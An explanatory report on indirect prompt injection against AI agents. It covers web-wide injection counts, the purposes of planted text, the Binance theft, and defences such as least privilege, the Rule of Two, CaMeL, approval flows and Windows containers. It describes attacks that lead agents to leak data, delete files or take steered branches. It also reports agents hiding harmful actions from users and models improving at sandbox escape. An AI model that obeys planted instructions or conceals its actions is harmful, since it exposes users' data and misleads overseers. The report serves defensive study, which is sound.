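An organisation also has defences that most individuals lack. It can employ people to read logs, decide which connectors staff may use, and withdraw an agent's access everywhere at once. A thousand managed agents could therefore be safer than a thousand that people configure for themselves. However, these defences are much less useful before somebody notices an attack than after.

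Suppose 50 agents an hour read a hostile message and half of them obey it. The damage depends on how long the message stays available:

agents that obey = 50 × 0.5 × (hours to notice + hours to respond)

| Hours to notice | Hours to respond | Agents that obey |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 375 |
| 10 | 1 | 275 |
| 1 | 5 | 150 |
| 1 | 1 | 50 |

In this example, a central team that cuts its response time from five hours to one prevents 100 compromises, while cutting the time to notice the attack from ten hours to one prevents 225. Central management can help with both, but fast revocation does little on its own if the log looks normal and nobody notices the attack until a customer complains. If all 1,000 agents read the message in the same minute, as scheduled agents might, even a good team will be too late to stop them from following the message's instructions and can only limit the damage.

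#### Patching

Central patching can be very fast for the customer. In June 2026 Microsoft fixed SearchLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that needed one click on a crafted link and could expose a user's email. According to Daily Security Review's *CVE-2026-42824*, Microsoft applied the patch on its own servers before the disclosure on June 15, and administrators did not need to do anything. The speed came from the vendor's control of the service rather than the customer's management of it, so an individual subscriber to a hosted assistant benefits in the same way.

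The customer also has to wait for the vendor to fix flaws. Microsoft took 52 days to patch Copilot Studio, and Salesforce took seven to eleven weeks to fix SalesBleed. A company's security team could not have responded to those flaws before it knew about them, although narrower permissions would still have limited the damage. Central management has a clearer advantage with connectors on employees' own machines, where an administrator can install updates that users might put off for months.

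#### Approving connectors and limiting access

A company can review connectors on behalf of all its employees. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Flags MCP Tool Descriptions as Hidden AI Agent Attack Path* recommends that it keep an inventory of MCP servers, approve particular publishers and servers, and switch off settings that allow them all. One review is not enough, because someone could later change the description that an agent reads to learn how to use a tool, while the tool's name and visible summary stay the same. If 1,000 employees use an approved connector, a harmful change reaches all of their agents, whereas a change to an obscure connector that one person picked would harm only that person.

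Administrators can also restrict which areas of Azure DevOps an agent reaches through the connector, such as work items, code repositories or wikis, according to a guide from Defra, the UK's environment department (*Azure DevOps Model Context Protocol (MCP) Server*). An agent that only reviews code may need just one of these. Manifold's demonstration depended on an agent having more access than the review required, so this restriction could have contained it even without Microsoft's fix.

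#### Agents the centre does not know about

These controls cover only the agents the security team knows about. Copilot Studio lets employees build an agent without writing code and connect it to company data. Tenable found that a simple injection could make such an agent disclose several customers' records, including credit card details, or book a free holiday. The builder may know the business task well and have no reason to think about who else can write to the agent. A company that makes agents easy to build will have more to review, and their builders may not ask for a review.

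Revoking access can also be harder when agents share an account. If 40 agents use one service account, disabling it stops the compromised agent and the other 39, perhaps including the one that answers customers. A manager who is unsure whether an attack is happening may therefore wait. If each agent has its own account, the team can disable one with little disruption and later see which agent did what. The company has to set up these accounts before an attack, when they seem like needless administration.

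## What has happened outside research?

Researchers carried out nearly all the attacks described so far, usually on their own accounts. Reports of attacks by other people often use the phrase "in the wild", which can mean anything from a line of text on a web page to a theft. They are easier to compare when sorted into four levels by what they establish:

1. Somebody put injected text where an agent could read it.
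2. An agent read it.
3. The agent followed it.
4. Somebody lost data, money or working systems as a result.

Each level requires evidence for the ones before it. A theft that involved an AI tool doesn't reach the fourth level unless somebody shows that the tool read injected text and acted on it. Most published figures cover only the first level, because anyone can search the public web, but usually only an agent's operator has a record of what the agent read and did.

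### Counting injections on the web

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) give the most detailed count in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They searched about half of the October 2025 snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 phrases typical of known injections. That half covered 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites). They found 27,860 matches, but more than half were harmless, such as tutorials and news articles about prompt injection. After manual checks, 12,075 injections remained, on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts, or about one page in 124,000 and one host in 87,000.

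The researchers found another 3,312 injections through Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected machines, for a total of 15,387. They searched those two specifically for injections, so only the Common Crawl figures indicate how common injections are.

Site operators had placed 78% of the injections on their own sites. Another 20% were in material that platforms host for others, such as job advertisements, and only 1.4% were in comments and other posts by users. An outsider who wanted to reach agents through somebody else's website would have to use hosted material or user posts.

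The researchers also inferred what each injection was for:

| Apparent aim | Injections | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 | 58% |
| Prevent reuse of personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 27% |
| Expose a visitor as a bot | 3,096 | 20% |
| Override the model's instructions for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 17% |
| Promote a product, website or job applicant | 1,521 | 10% |
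| Extract secrets | 13 | 0.1% |

The shares total more than 100% because one injection can have several aims. Most demonstrations by researchers involve data theft, but only 13 of these injections attempted it, and nine of those asked only for the model's system prompt. Another 157, counted in the first row, tried to make the AI system run commands, some of which would have deleted files or databases.

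Many of the rest come from site owners who don't want AI companies to collect their material. Khodayari and colleagues describe a conflict between websites and automated visitors in which neither side is simply at fault. Text addressed to machines can also be protective. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, opens an article about injections with a note telling AI agents not to follow the examples in it.

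54 templates accounted for 95% of the injections, so a filter for known wording could catch most of this collection. The researchers found year-old copies of some of the pages, and 66% of those copies already contained an injection. AI crawlers have therefore probably read many of these injections, which would be the second level, but the researchers did not observe any such visits.

Khodayari and colleagues' search method also limited what they could find. Of the injections they found, 99% openly told the model to abandon its task, partly because they searched for phrases of that kind. The search would probably not have matched the harmless-looking requests that worked so well in Zhang and colleagues' tests. It could also miss injections in other languages, in images, behind a login, or on pages that show different text to AI visitors, so Khodayari and colleagues treat their count as a minimum.

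### How models responded to the injections

Khodayari and colleagues tested whether this text has any effect by asking 13 models to summarise pages containing 100 different injections, each on its original page. Each model received every page in four formats, which made 5,200 runs. The researchers checked the results by hand and found 81 runs (1.6%) in which the model had followed the injection instead of summarising the page.

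| What the model received | Followed the injection | Run ended in an error |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text taken from the page | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| The page's HTML code | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| A structured snapshot of the displayed page | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| The server's complete response | 0.2% | 25.8% |

About 87% of the injections in the whole collection were invisible to a human visitor. Richer formats preserve clues that a passage was hidden, but in plain text it looks like any other sentence. Errors were common in the longest formats because some pages didn't fit in the model's context. Khodayari and colleagues therefore warn against interpreting the low rates for those formats as resistance, but the errors explain only a small part of the difference. Excluding failed runs raises the rate for HTML from 1.1% to about 1.4%, still far below the rate for plain text.

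Small open models were the most susceptible and followed 8.0% of plain-text injections. Closed-source models, such as OpenAI's GPT series, followed 0.6% of injections across all formats. In six runs, the model flagged the injection but still followed it.

These runs used real injections, but they do not reach the third level because the researchers supplied the pages and the task. The models also had no tools. A run counted as a success if, for example, the model wrote the summary in German, which does not show that an agent would have sent out a file.

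Combining the two parts of the study gives a rough estimate. If one page in 124,000 has an injection and 1.6% of injections work, an agent that summarised random pages would follow an injection about once in eight million pages, and usually the only result would be a spoiled summary. The true figure could be quite different, because agents don't choose pages at random and the test did not weight injections by how common they are. The estimate also doesn't cover targeted attacks, in which an attacker can send an injection directly to the agent, for example by email, instead of waiting for it to find a particular page.

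### Google and the security vendors

Google published the results of its own search of Common Crawl in April 2026. Software looked for known phrases, Google's Gemini model judged what the suspicious text was for, and then people reviewed the results. Most of the injections were pranks, attempts to promote a business, advice to AI systems on how to summarise a page, or attempts to keep AI systems away. A small number tried to steal data, but they were less sophisticated than the attacks researchers had published in 2025. Google concluded that attackers had not yet used that research at scale. Some sites had text telling AI agents to delete all the files on a user's machine, which Google thought was unlikely to work.

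Google also found that malicious injections increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. It did not publish the underlying counts, so the increase could have been from 25 to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. Google expects more and better attacks because agents have become more valuable targets and attackers can use agents to reduce their own costs. One of the promotional injections already appeared to come from an automated marketing tool for search engines.

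Unit 42, the research team at Palo Alto Networks, gave a more alarming account in March 2026, reporting that indirect prompt injection was "being actively weaponized". Its clearest example is a scam ad for military glasses, which the team first reported in December 2025. The page contained 24 separate attempts to get an AI ad reviewer to approve the ad. Unlike most of the pranks, this had an obvious commercial motive. But Palo Alto Networks knows of no confirmed case of such an attack working on an ad reviewer in actual use. Other pages tried to make an agent pay for a subscription or send $5,000 to a stranger's account, but the company does not report that any agent did.

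The company ranks injections by the attacker's intent, so an instruction to delete a database is "critical" even if no agent that reads it can delete one. It classed 14.2% of its detections as attempts to destroy data, whereas attempts to run commands of any kind made up 1% of Khodayari and colleagues' collection. The company used its own monitoring data instead of a public archive, so the two samples probably contain different kinds of website. The company doesn't say how many detections its percentages are based on, and it gives the share of attempts to get past content moderation as 9.5% in the text and 5.5% in a chart.

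In *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, another security company, Forcepoint, reports ten verified injections on live websites. The attackers' aims included financial fraud and the theft of API keys, which programs use as passwords.

Both companies sell protection, and Palo Alto Networks recommends its own products in the same article. That is a reason to be cautious about words like "weaponized", but not to doubt that the text exists, since Khodayari and colleagues found similar text in an academic study. All four reports are evidence at the first level. None of them documents an agent reading and following an injection outside a test.

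Forever Security found malware instructions in a customer's Downloads folder. The agent obeyed them, but monitoring software prevented any loss, so the incident reaches the third level but not the fourth.

### The Binance theft

On October 29, 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion in digital assets from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. An internal AI tool played a part in the theft, but that does not establish whether anyone used prompt injection.

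Binance's *Security Incident Update*, published the next day, said that the attacker might have compromised an engineer's laptop, used it to get into an internal service, and submitted withdrawals from there. Binance had found no sign that the private keys to its wallets had leaked. A fuller account followed in early November, and press reports of it describe a chain that crossed several boundaries:

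1. During a fake recruitment process, an engineer downloaded a technical test that contained malware. The attackers also used a tampered download for developers.
2. The attackers moved from one developer's device to others. According to EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026), internal AI tools helped them reach the devices of engineers who worked on wallets.
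3. From there they reached a service that authorises wallet transactions and submitted the withdrawals.

It is not established that the Binance attackers used injected instructions to hijack the AI tool. They already controlled a developer's device and may not have needed indirect prompt injection. An attacker with that control can misuse the tool in other ways, such as giving it orders under the developer's login or changing its software or settings.

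According to Makhana Mornings' *Binance’s incident report puts developer access in focus* (2026), Binance's account is preliminary, has not yet been independently reviewed, and does not establish that an AI planned or carried out the theft by itself. Cabral's *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (2026) reports that Binance has since rebuilt systems and withdrawn the affected engineers' credentials. Those repairs would make sense after any of the three kinds of misuse, so they don't show which one occurred.

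Ori Segal, a security executive interviewed in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, argues that the AI tool was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI. This makes the case relevant to anyone who gives an agent wide access, because a thief can use a hijacked tool no matter how they got control of it. The theft can't yet be placed on the scale as evidence about prompt injection. If the review finds that the tool followed planted text, the theft would go at the fourth level.

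### Is the harm rare, or hard to see?

Researchers have demonstrated dozens of attacks, but no case described here is a confirmed loss caused by an outsider's prompt injection. One explanation is that such losses are rare. Microsoft said that EchoLeak had affected no customers, and OpenAI knew of no real incident involving self-copying injections. Google suggests that criminals have rarely used injection because they consider whether an attack is worth the effort, and until recently injection was difficult and compromised AI systems often could not carry out harmful actions reliably. The Binance thieves were able to begin with a fake job interview and malware instead.

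The other explanation is that victims don't notice the attacks or don't report them. In tests, agents often hid what they had done or completed the user's task alongside the attacker's, and the resulting log entries can look like normal work. Forever Security found its case only because the customer had monitoring software on the machine. The web searches also miss attacks on companies that arrive through emails, support tickets or private documents, because these never appear in Common Crawl. An agent with system-wide access does much of its reading in such places.

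A case becomes public only if it passes through several stages:

public cases = successful attacks × share noticed × share traced to an injection × share disclosed

If there were 200 successful attacks, and victims noticed 20% of them, traced half of those to injected text and disclosed 10% of the attacks they traced, the public would learn of two. Nobody knows the real shares, so a short list of public cases is compatible with a small problem or a fairly large one, and is not evidence of many hidden attacks.

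The lack of confirmed cases is fairly good evidence that injections have not yet caused much visible damage, but much weaker evidence that they have not been used to steal information. People usually notice when money disappears or files are deleted, and they have a reason to find out why. If injections were regularly emptying accounts or wiping disks, some cases would probably have come to light by now. When data is copied, the original stays where it was, so the owner may never notice.

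## Which limits on an agent's access reduce the harm?

A company may never notice that its data was stolen, so it cannot rely on repairing the damage afterwards. Limits on what an agent can do must be in place before the agent reads anything hostile.

Training, filters and labels on untrusted text help the model resist an attack, which lowers the attack success rate in the earlier formula for expected loss. Fixed rules, such as file permissions, apply whatever the model decides, and they mostly lower the damage per successful attack. They also limit accidents, and OpenAI advises companies to use authorisation controls that still work "when agents are mistaken or misaligned".

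### Four limits and their costs

| Limit | What it does | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Gives the agent only the permissions its task needs | The agent has to stop if the task turns out to need more |
| Sandbox | Confines the agent's programs to certain files and network addresses | Work that spans several applications may fail |
| Separate account | Gives the agent its own login and permissions | Somebody has to manage the account and share files with it |
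| Limits on outward channels | Block data from going to unapproved destinations | The agent can't use a new website or contact by itself |

Least privilege can remove most of the routes for a leak. The general assistant in the earlier count had 120. To answer one email about a meeting date, it only needs to read the mailbox and calendar, both of which may contain outsiders' text, and send a reply. That leaves 2 sources × 2 stores × 1 channel = 4 routes. Limiting the reply to the original sender would not close them all, because the sender could be the attacker. The main drawback is that somebody has to work out the permissions before each task, and people buy general assistants partly to avoid that planning.

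A sandbox protects only what is outside it. If a user gives a sandboxed agent a project folder containing a password file and leaves network access on, the agent can still leak the password. Users may also have to turn the sandbox on. Sophos, a security company, notes that OpenClaw can run each session's tool calls in a separate container but does not do so by default. OpenClaw's documentation says this container is "not a perfect security boundary".

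A separate account makes it easier to cut off an agent and trace its actions, but the account reduces harm only if its permissions are narrow. The service account in the earlier example was separate from every employee's login, yet it could open all 100,000 customer records.

Limiting how and where an agent can send data is the most direct protection against data theft. But a list of approved destinations has to be kept up to date, as Salesforce's expired domain showed, and it doesn't stop an agent from deleting files.

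### Designing for an agent that will be misled

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (March 2026) argues that designers should assume some attacks will succeed. In OpenAI's experience, the most effective injections increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation that fraudsters use on people. One example from 2025, which looked like a routine message about staff records, worked in half of the tests with one particular user request. A filter has to detect whether such a message is deceptive, often without any information about the sender or the business. OpenAI writes that filters usually miss these attacks.

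OpenAI compares an agent to a customer service worker who can give refunds. Some customers' lies will work, so the employer uses software to cap refunds and flag suspicious messages, so that one deceived worker can't do much damage. OpenAI recommends asking what controls would apply to a person in the agent's position and applying the same ones to the agent.

A cap on an agent's transactions should apply to the total as well as to each transaction. If a company caps each refund at $50 but sets no daily total, a lie that works on the agent once may work in 1,000 conversations and cost the company $50,000.

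ChatGPT has a control of this kind, called Safe Url. An attacker needs a way to influence the agent and an action that becomes dangerous under that influence, such as opening a web address. Safe Url checks the action. If ChatGPT is about to send a third party something it learned in the conversation, Safe Url either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the request and tells the agent to find another way. The check also covers pages the agent opens in Atlas. OpenAI says that most of the attacks it knows of fail earlier because the model refuses, but it doesn't say how many of the rest Safe Url catches.

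### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns Willison's lethal trifecta into a design rule. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse injections, an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

- **A:** It can process untrusted input.
- **B:** It can reach sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** It can change things or communicate with the outside.

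If an agent needs all three, a person has to approve its actions, or the developer has to provide some other reliable check.

Meta applies the rule to an assistant that handles a user's email:

| Property removed | How the assistant would work | What the user loses |
|---|---|---|
| A | It reads mail only from trusted senders | Help with mail from strangers |
| B | It runs in a test environment with no sensitive data | Help with the real mailbox |
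| C | It writes only to trusted recipients, or a person checks each draft | Fully automatic replies |

The third property is broader than Willison's condition about communication because it includes changing files or settings, so the rule also covers damage done without sending data out. The developer still has to decide what counts as sensitive. An agent that reads web pages and can delete files in one folder has properties A and C. Whether it also has B depends on how much losing those files would matter to the user.

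Meta allows an agent to change its properties partway through a session if the change breaks the path from attacker to damage. For example, an agent could browse the web, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal data. The attacker's text might still be in the context and distort the answer, but the agent could not send the data out. Communication would have to stay off for the rest of the session.

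The rule works less well for agents that keep notes. Under the rule, a new session with a fresh context counts as a clean start, but saved notes can carry an injected instruction into it. A developer should count saved notes as untrusted input if any earlier session had property A. Trusted senders are a similar problem, because a colleague may unknowingly pass on a document that contains an outsider's instructions.

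Meta presents the rule as an addition to least privilege and acknowledges that it doesn't fit some popular uses, such as background agents, where asking for approval is disruptive or ineffective. An agent with system-wide access has all three properties from the start, so under the rule it would need supervision for as long as it kept them.

### CaMeL: a plan made before the agent reads anything

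CaMeL is meant to let an agent use private data, untrusted text and outward channels in one task without letting the text choose the agent's actions. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced it in *Defeating prompt injections by design* (2025). It builds on Willison's 2023 proposal to use one model for planning and another for reading.

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, illustrate the idea with a user who wants an agent to find some meeting notes and send a summary to a particular employee. CaMeL would handle the request like this:

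1. The planning model receives the user's request and descriptions of the available tools. It does not receive the notes.
2. It writes a short program that finds the notes, has them summarised and sends the summary to the employee.
3. Ordinary software, called the interpreter, runs the program. It fetches the notes and stores them as a value that the planning model never sees.
4. A second model, which has no tools, reads the notes and returns a summary.
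5. The interpreter keeps a record of where each value came from and who may read it. The summary is derived from the notes, so the record for the notes applies to it too.
6. Before sending the email, the interpreter checks this record against a security policy. It could refuse, for example, if the recipient had no right to read the notes.

An attacker who has written in the notes can mislead the second model, but that model can only return text. The program was complete before the second model read the notes, so the attacker cannot add a step that sends another email. Security engineers call this control-flow integrity, meaning that the agent takes only the steps the original plan allows. This protection does not depend on either model detecting the attack.

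The attacker can still change the data that passes through the plan, for instance to make the summary false. If the user had asked the agent to write to whoever the notes named as project leader, the attacker could have supplied the name. Only the policy check in the sixth step could then prevent a leak, and only if somebody had written a suitable policy. CaMeL also has trouble with requests such as "do what this email asks", because the planning model cannot write the steps without reading the email.

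#### Why the protection fails between agents

Peters-Gill and colleagues found another gap when several agents work together, even if each uses CaMeL. They built a system in which a coordinating agent could call a database agent and a messaging agent. They planted an instruction in the database, and the user asked the system to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack.

The database agent and the coordinator both treated the retrieved text as data, and their plans did not change. The coordinator then put the summary in its request to the messaging agent. That agent's planning model treated the whole request, including the planted text, as its user's instruction and added an email that sent the applicants' details to an outsider. The text lost its label as data when it passed between agents, much as an injected instruction does when an agent saves it to a memory file.

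The researchers proved that any such hierarchy of two or more agents loses control-flow integrity if at least one tool returns untrusted data and the agents are flexible enough to pass one tool's results to another. Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each request one agent sends another into an instruction and a separate set of data. The interpreter blocks anything derived from a tool's output from entering the instruction, and the receiving agent's planning model never receives the data.

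#### Results

According to Peters-Gill and colleagues, the original tests used AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 35 attack goals in settings such as banking and travel. CaMeL was much more secure there than Spotlighting and two other common defences, at a fairly modest cost in completed tasks. Peters-Gill and colleagues adapted the benchmark for teams of agents and ran 949 attacks against each combination of model and defence:

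| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Every attack that succeeded against the individually protected agents used the gap between agents. The researchers had configured no security policies, so these results came only from separating the plan from the data.

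The benchmark provides little evidence of the benefit for the newest models, because its attacks rarely or never worked on them anyway. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that GPT-5.5's attack success rate of zero does not mean it is immune to stronger attacks. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite also had a low rate, but it completed only 28% of the ordinary tasks and may have been too weak to carry out the attacks.

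CaMeL's drawback was clearer on AssetOpsBench, a set of professional tasks that a coordinator delegates to four specialised agents. On the 112 tasks that the agents could complete as written, adding CaMeL to each agent lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points. For the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the average drop was 13.4 points. Multi-CaMeL lowered the rate by a further 3.2 points across all models and 0.85 points for those two.

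Part of the difficulty is that the planning model has to write code for a tool's output before seeing it, so the researchers had to add a full description of the output format to every tool. They consider this a modest, one-time job, but it would be a bigger one for a user who keeps adding connectors from different developers.

CaMeL reduces task performance least for the strongest models, which also have the least security to gain from it on this benchmark. The reason to use it with them is that control-flow integrity applies to new attacks that the benchmark does not contain, as well as to known ones.

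### Extending CaMeL to the whole screen

CaMeL is harder to apply to an agent that works through a mouse and keyboard. Such an agent normally looks at the screen after every step to decide on the next one, but CaMeL doesn't let the planning model see the screen at all. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by having the planning model prepare for many possible screens in advance.

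The resulting plan has branches. At each stage, a second model describes what is on the screen. A separate check compares that description with a condition in the plan, such as whether the login page is open, and returns only yes or no. The interpreter then takes the matching branch. Because the plan has to cover many situations, it averages 213 lines of code and about 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and about four branches for AgentDojo. The agent uses only about half of the plan on any given run.

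#### The cost in completed tasks

Foerster and colleagues report that their design retains up to 57% of a frontier model's performance on OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in programs such as Chrome and LibreOffice. That figure allows five attempts per task. It comes from 109 tasks which, judging by the totals in the paper, are the ones that an unprotected agent using Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed:

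| Attempts allowed | Tasks completed with CaMeL | Share of the 109 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 | 28% |
| 2 | 46 | 42% |
| 3 | 57 | 52% |
| 5 | 62 | 57% |

A user who runs the protected agent once would therefore lose about seven in ten of the tasks. The true loss is probably somewhat smaller, because the unprotected agent would also fail some of these tasks on a second run. The five-attempt figure counts a task as completed if any attempt worked. A user would get that result only if something could pick out the successful attempt, and on a real computer the failed attempts might already have changed files or sent messages.

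The paper also reports an improvement of up to 19% for small open models. This figure compares three attempts by a protected agent with the standard score of UI-TARS, a small model that controls a computer. In a single attempt, the protected version completed 51 of the 339 tasks that software can check automatically, while the unprotected score implies about 60. Protection therefore reduced this model's performance by a fairly small amount, even though the protected version had the help of a separate planning model.

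Token use was less of an obstacle. Foerster and colleagues put the overhead at 1.88 times the unprotected agent's tokens. Fides, a related design that consults the planning model again at every step, had an overhead of 29.6 times.

#### The gap that remains

An attacker cannot add a step to the plan, but may be able to mislead the model that processes the screen by changing what appears on it. The agent then takes a branch that was already in the plan but is wrong for the situation, and could end up on the attacker's website. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. They tried checking the model's output against the page's underlying code and using a second model as another check, but some attacks got past both.

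Security policies help less with clicks than with email or files. A tool that sends email takes a recipient and a message, so software can apply a rule about who may receive private data. A click specifies only a position on the screen, so the interpreter cannot determine whether it will close a window or approve a payment without relying on the model, which the attacker may have manipulated.

### LivePI's two-layer defence

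Zhao and colleagues tested a defence for LivePI's OpenClaw installation that doesn't require a new kind of agent. The first layer searches incoming text for patterns typical of injections. The second checks each tool call before it runs, considering the tool, the requested action, and whether the agent has already read suspicious text in that session. Fixed rules then allow the call, block it, or hold it until a person approves. The researchers added seven rules for this installation, covering resources such as wallet credentials.

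The agent running GPT-5.3-Codex followed 46 of LivePI's 169 attacks without the defence, and none achieved the attacker's goal with it. The researchers then ran 123 ordinary tasks to see how often the defence interrupted them. It held eight of the 899 tool calls for review and blocked one, a total of 1%. These nine interruptions affected at most nine tasks, or 7%.

Zhao and colleagues do not claim that the defence would protect other agents equally well. They wrote the rules for the kinds of attack in LivePI and then tested them on LivePI. They used only one model, GPT-5.3-Codex, so the result could be partly due to the model rather than the rules. The ordinary tasks seldom involved the resources that the custom rules protect, so a user who often works with a wallet or firewall settings might see many more interruptions.

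Two other features of the test favour the defence. The attacks were fixed in advance, so nobody tried to write one that would get around the rules. An attack also counted as stopped if the defence sent it to a person for review, even though a real user might have approved it.

### When a person has to approve

The Rule of Two, Safe Url and LivePI's defence all require a person to make some decisions. A review rate that is manageable for one user can be far too high for an organisation. In the earlier example, a company's 1,000 agents made 200,000 tool calls a day. At LivePI's rate of eight reviews in 899 calls, they would produce about 1,780 approval requests a day. If each took a minute to read, reviewing them would take about 30 hours a day.

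People also learn to stop reading requests that come often. Suppose an agent asks for approval 50 times a day, and one request in 1,000 is hostile. The user sees a hostile request about once every 20 days, and a user who approves everything unread is right 99.9% of the time. Meta notes that a design that follows its rule can still fail, for example through a user "blindly confirming" a warning. Careful reading doesn't always help either. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, inexperienced people approved about seven in ten harmful requests.

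The wording of an approval request can also mislead people. In Dziemian and colleagues' competition, agents often took a harmful action and then wrote a reply that hid it. If the same model writes the summary that the user approves, an attacker may be able to influence both the action and its description. Ordinary software should therefore build the confirmation screen from the tool call, showing the actual recipient, file or address. Safe Url partly does this by showing the user the information that would be sent.

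If users approved a whole plan at the start, the agent would interrupt them less often. CaMeL makes this possible because the plan exists before the agent acts, and Foerster and colleagues count this among its advantages. But few users could check 213 lines of branching code. Approval is more dependable for questions users can answer from what they already know, such as whether to send a bank statement to an unfamiliar address. It is least dependable for technical steps such as installing a package.

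### Protections in Windows

Operating systems can enforce limits on every program, including an agent's harness. Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) describes a Windows preview feature that gives each agent its own account and a separate desktop session, called an agent workspace. The agent can work there in the background with a limited view of the user's activity. The feature is off by default, and only an administrator can turn it on, which enables it for everyone who uses the computer.

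An agent in a workspace has limited access to the user's personal files. It can request access to six folders: Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos. In the first version, turning the feature on gave agents read and write access to all six. Since December 2025, Windows has asked the user first, and the user can choose for each agent whether to always allow access, be asked each time, or never allow it.

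That choice covers all six folders. A user who wants an agent to sort holiday photographs also has to let it read and change everything in Documents. This falls short of the same page's principle that an agent's privileges should be "granular, specific and time bound". Many people keep most of the files they would mind losing in these six folders. Forever Security found its planted instruction file in one of them, Downloads. Agents can also open folders that every account on the computer can read and, by default, use any application installed for all users.

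#### Execution containers

In June 2026, Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* announced an early preview of a newer, more precise control called Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC). A developer or administrator lists the files and network addresses that an agent may use, and Windows enforces the list while the agent runs. Neither the model nor any code it writes can extend the list.

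*Microsoft Execution Containers* gives the example of a coding agent that has to update a website. The agent needs to change the website's code but only to read the production server's settings. Without a container, it might decide that editing the settings was the quickest solution and break the site. Windows refuses the edit if the agent runs in a container. But the container would not necessarily keep the settings private, because the agent can read them and could send them to any address it is allowed to contact.

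The degree of isolation varies, and each kind has a drawback:

| Kind of isolation | Suited to | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Process | Coding agents that need quick responses | Too restrictive for work with many long-running programs or a desktop |
| Session | Long tasks that run beside the user's own work | The first version had no interactive desktop |
| Small virtual machine | Sensitive data or untrusted code | Still planned in June 2026 |
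| Separate PC in the cloud | Large numbers of company agents | The agent works away from the user's own machine |

Microsoft plans the small virtual machines partly because research shows that models are getting better at escaping sandboxes. A virtual machine adds a hardware-enforced barrier. If an attacker takes over an agent on a cloud PC, the company can discard that PC.

MXC became generally available in October 2026. Millward (2026) reported in *Microsoft’s AI-Powered Windows Strategy* that administrators would "soon" be able to manage its containers through Intune, Microsoft's service for controlling company devices. In November, Microsoft added tools that let administrators find 60 types of agent on employees' computers, including Claude Code and Codex, and restrict those their employer has not approved (ThreatRoundup, *Microsoft Wants to Police the AI Agents on Your Windows PCs*,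 2026).

GitHub's Copilot CLI and OpenClaw can already run with MXC, but the protection depends on what the list allows the agent to access. If a developer allows the whole disk and an open network connection so that the agent never fails for lack of permission, the container prevents very little.

### The Five Eyes guidance

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026) advises organisations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, released this guidance jointly with partner agencies in the US, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK on May 1, 2026 (CISA, 2026).

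The agencies recommend giving each agent its own identity, with credentials that expire when the job is done. Software should check the agent's authority at every request, because a permission granted when the agent started may no longer be appropriate. Agents should not be able to change their own privileges or write to the logs that record their actions. The agencies give the example of an imaginary purchasing agent with wide access to finance, email and contracts. An attacker who compromises one minor tool gains all of that access and can approve payments, and the logs look legitimate because a trusted agent made them.

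The agencies want the system's designers or operators, not the agent, to decide which actions need human approval. Otherwise, an injection could cause the agent to treat an action as too minor to need it. The agencies recommend requiring approval for actions where a mistake would do serious harm, such as resetting a system, deleting important records or sending data out of the network.

The guidance makes well over a hundred recommendations but does not rank them or estimate how much each one helps. Some are fixed rules, while others, such as injection filters or a second agent that checks the first, depend on models. An organisation with little time could adopt several of the model-based measures and still have an agent with far too much access.

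Taken literally, the advice to avoid sensitive tasks would rule out many products that vendors now sell, including any assistant that reads a company's email. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners accept that consequence for now. Until security practices and standards mature, they want organisations to put containment and reversibility ahead of efficiency, and to consider whether a simpler tool could do the job or whether the task is needed. Reversibility helps most with damage to files and settings, which a company can restore from a backup. Because a leak can't be undone, agents that handle confidential data depend more on limits that apply before anything is sent.
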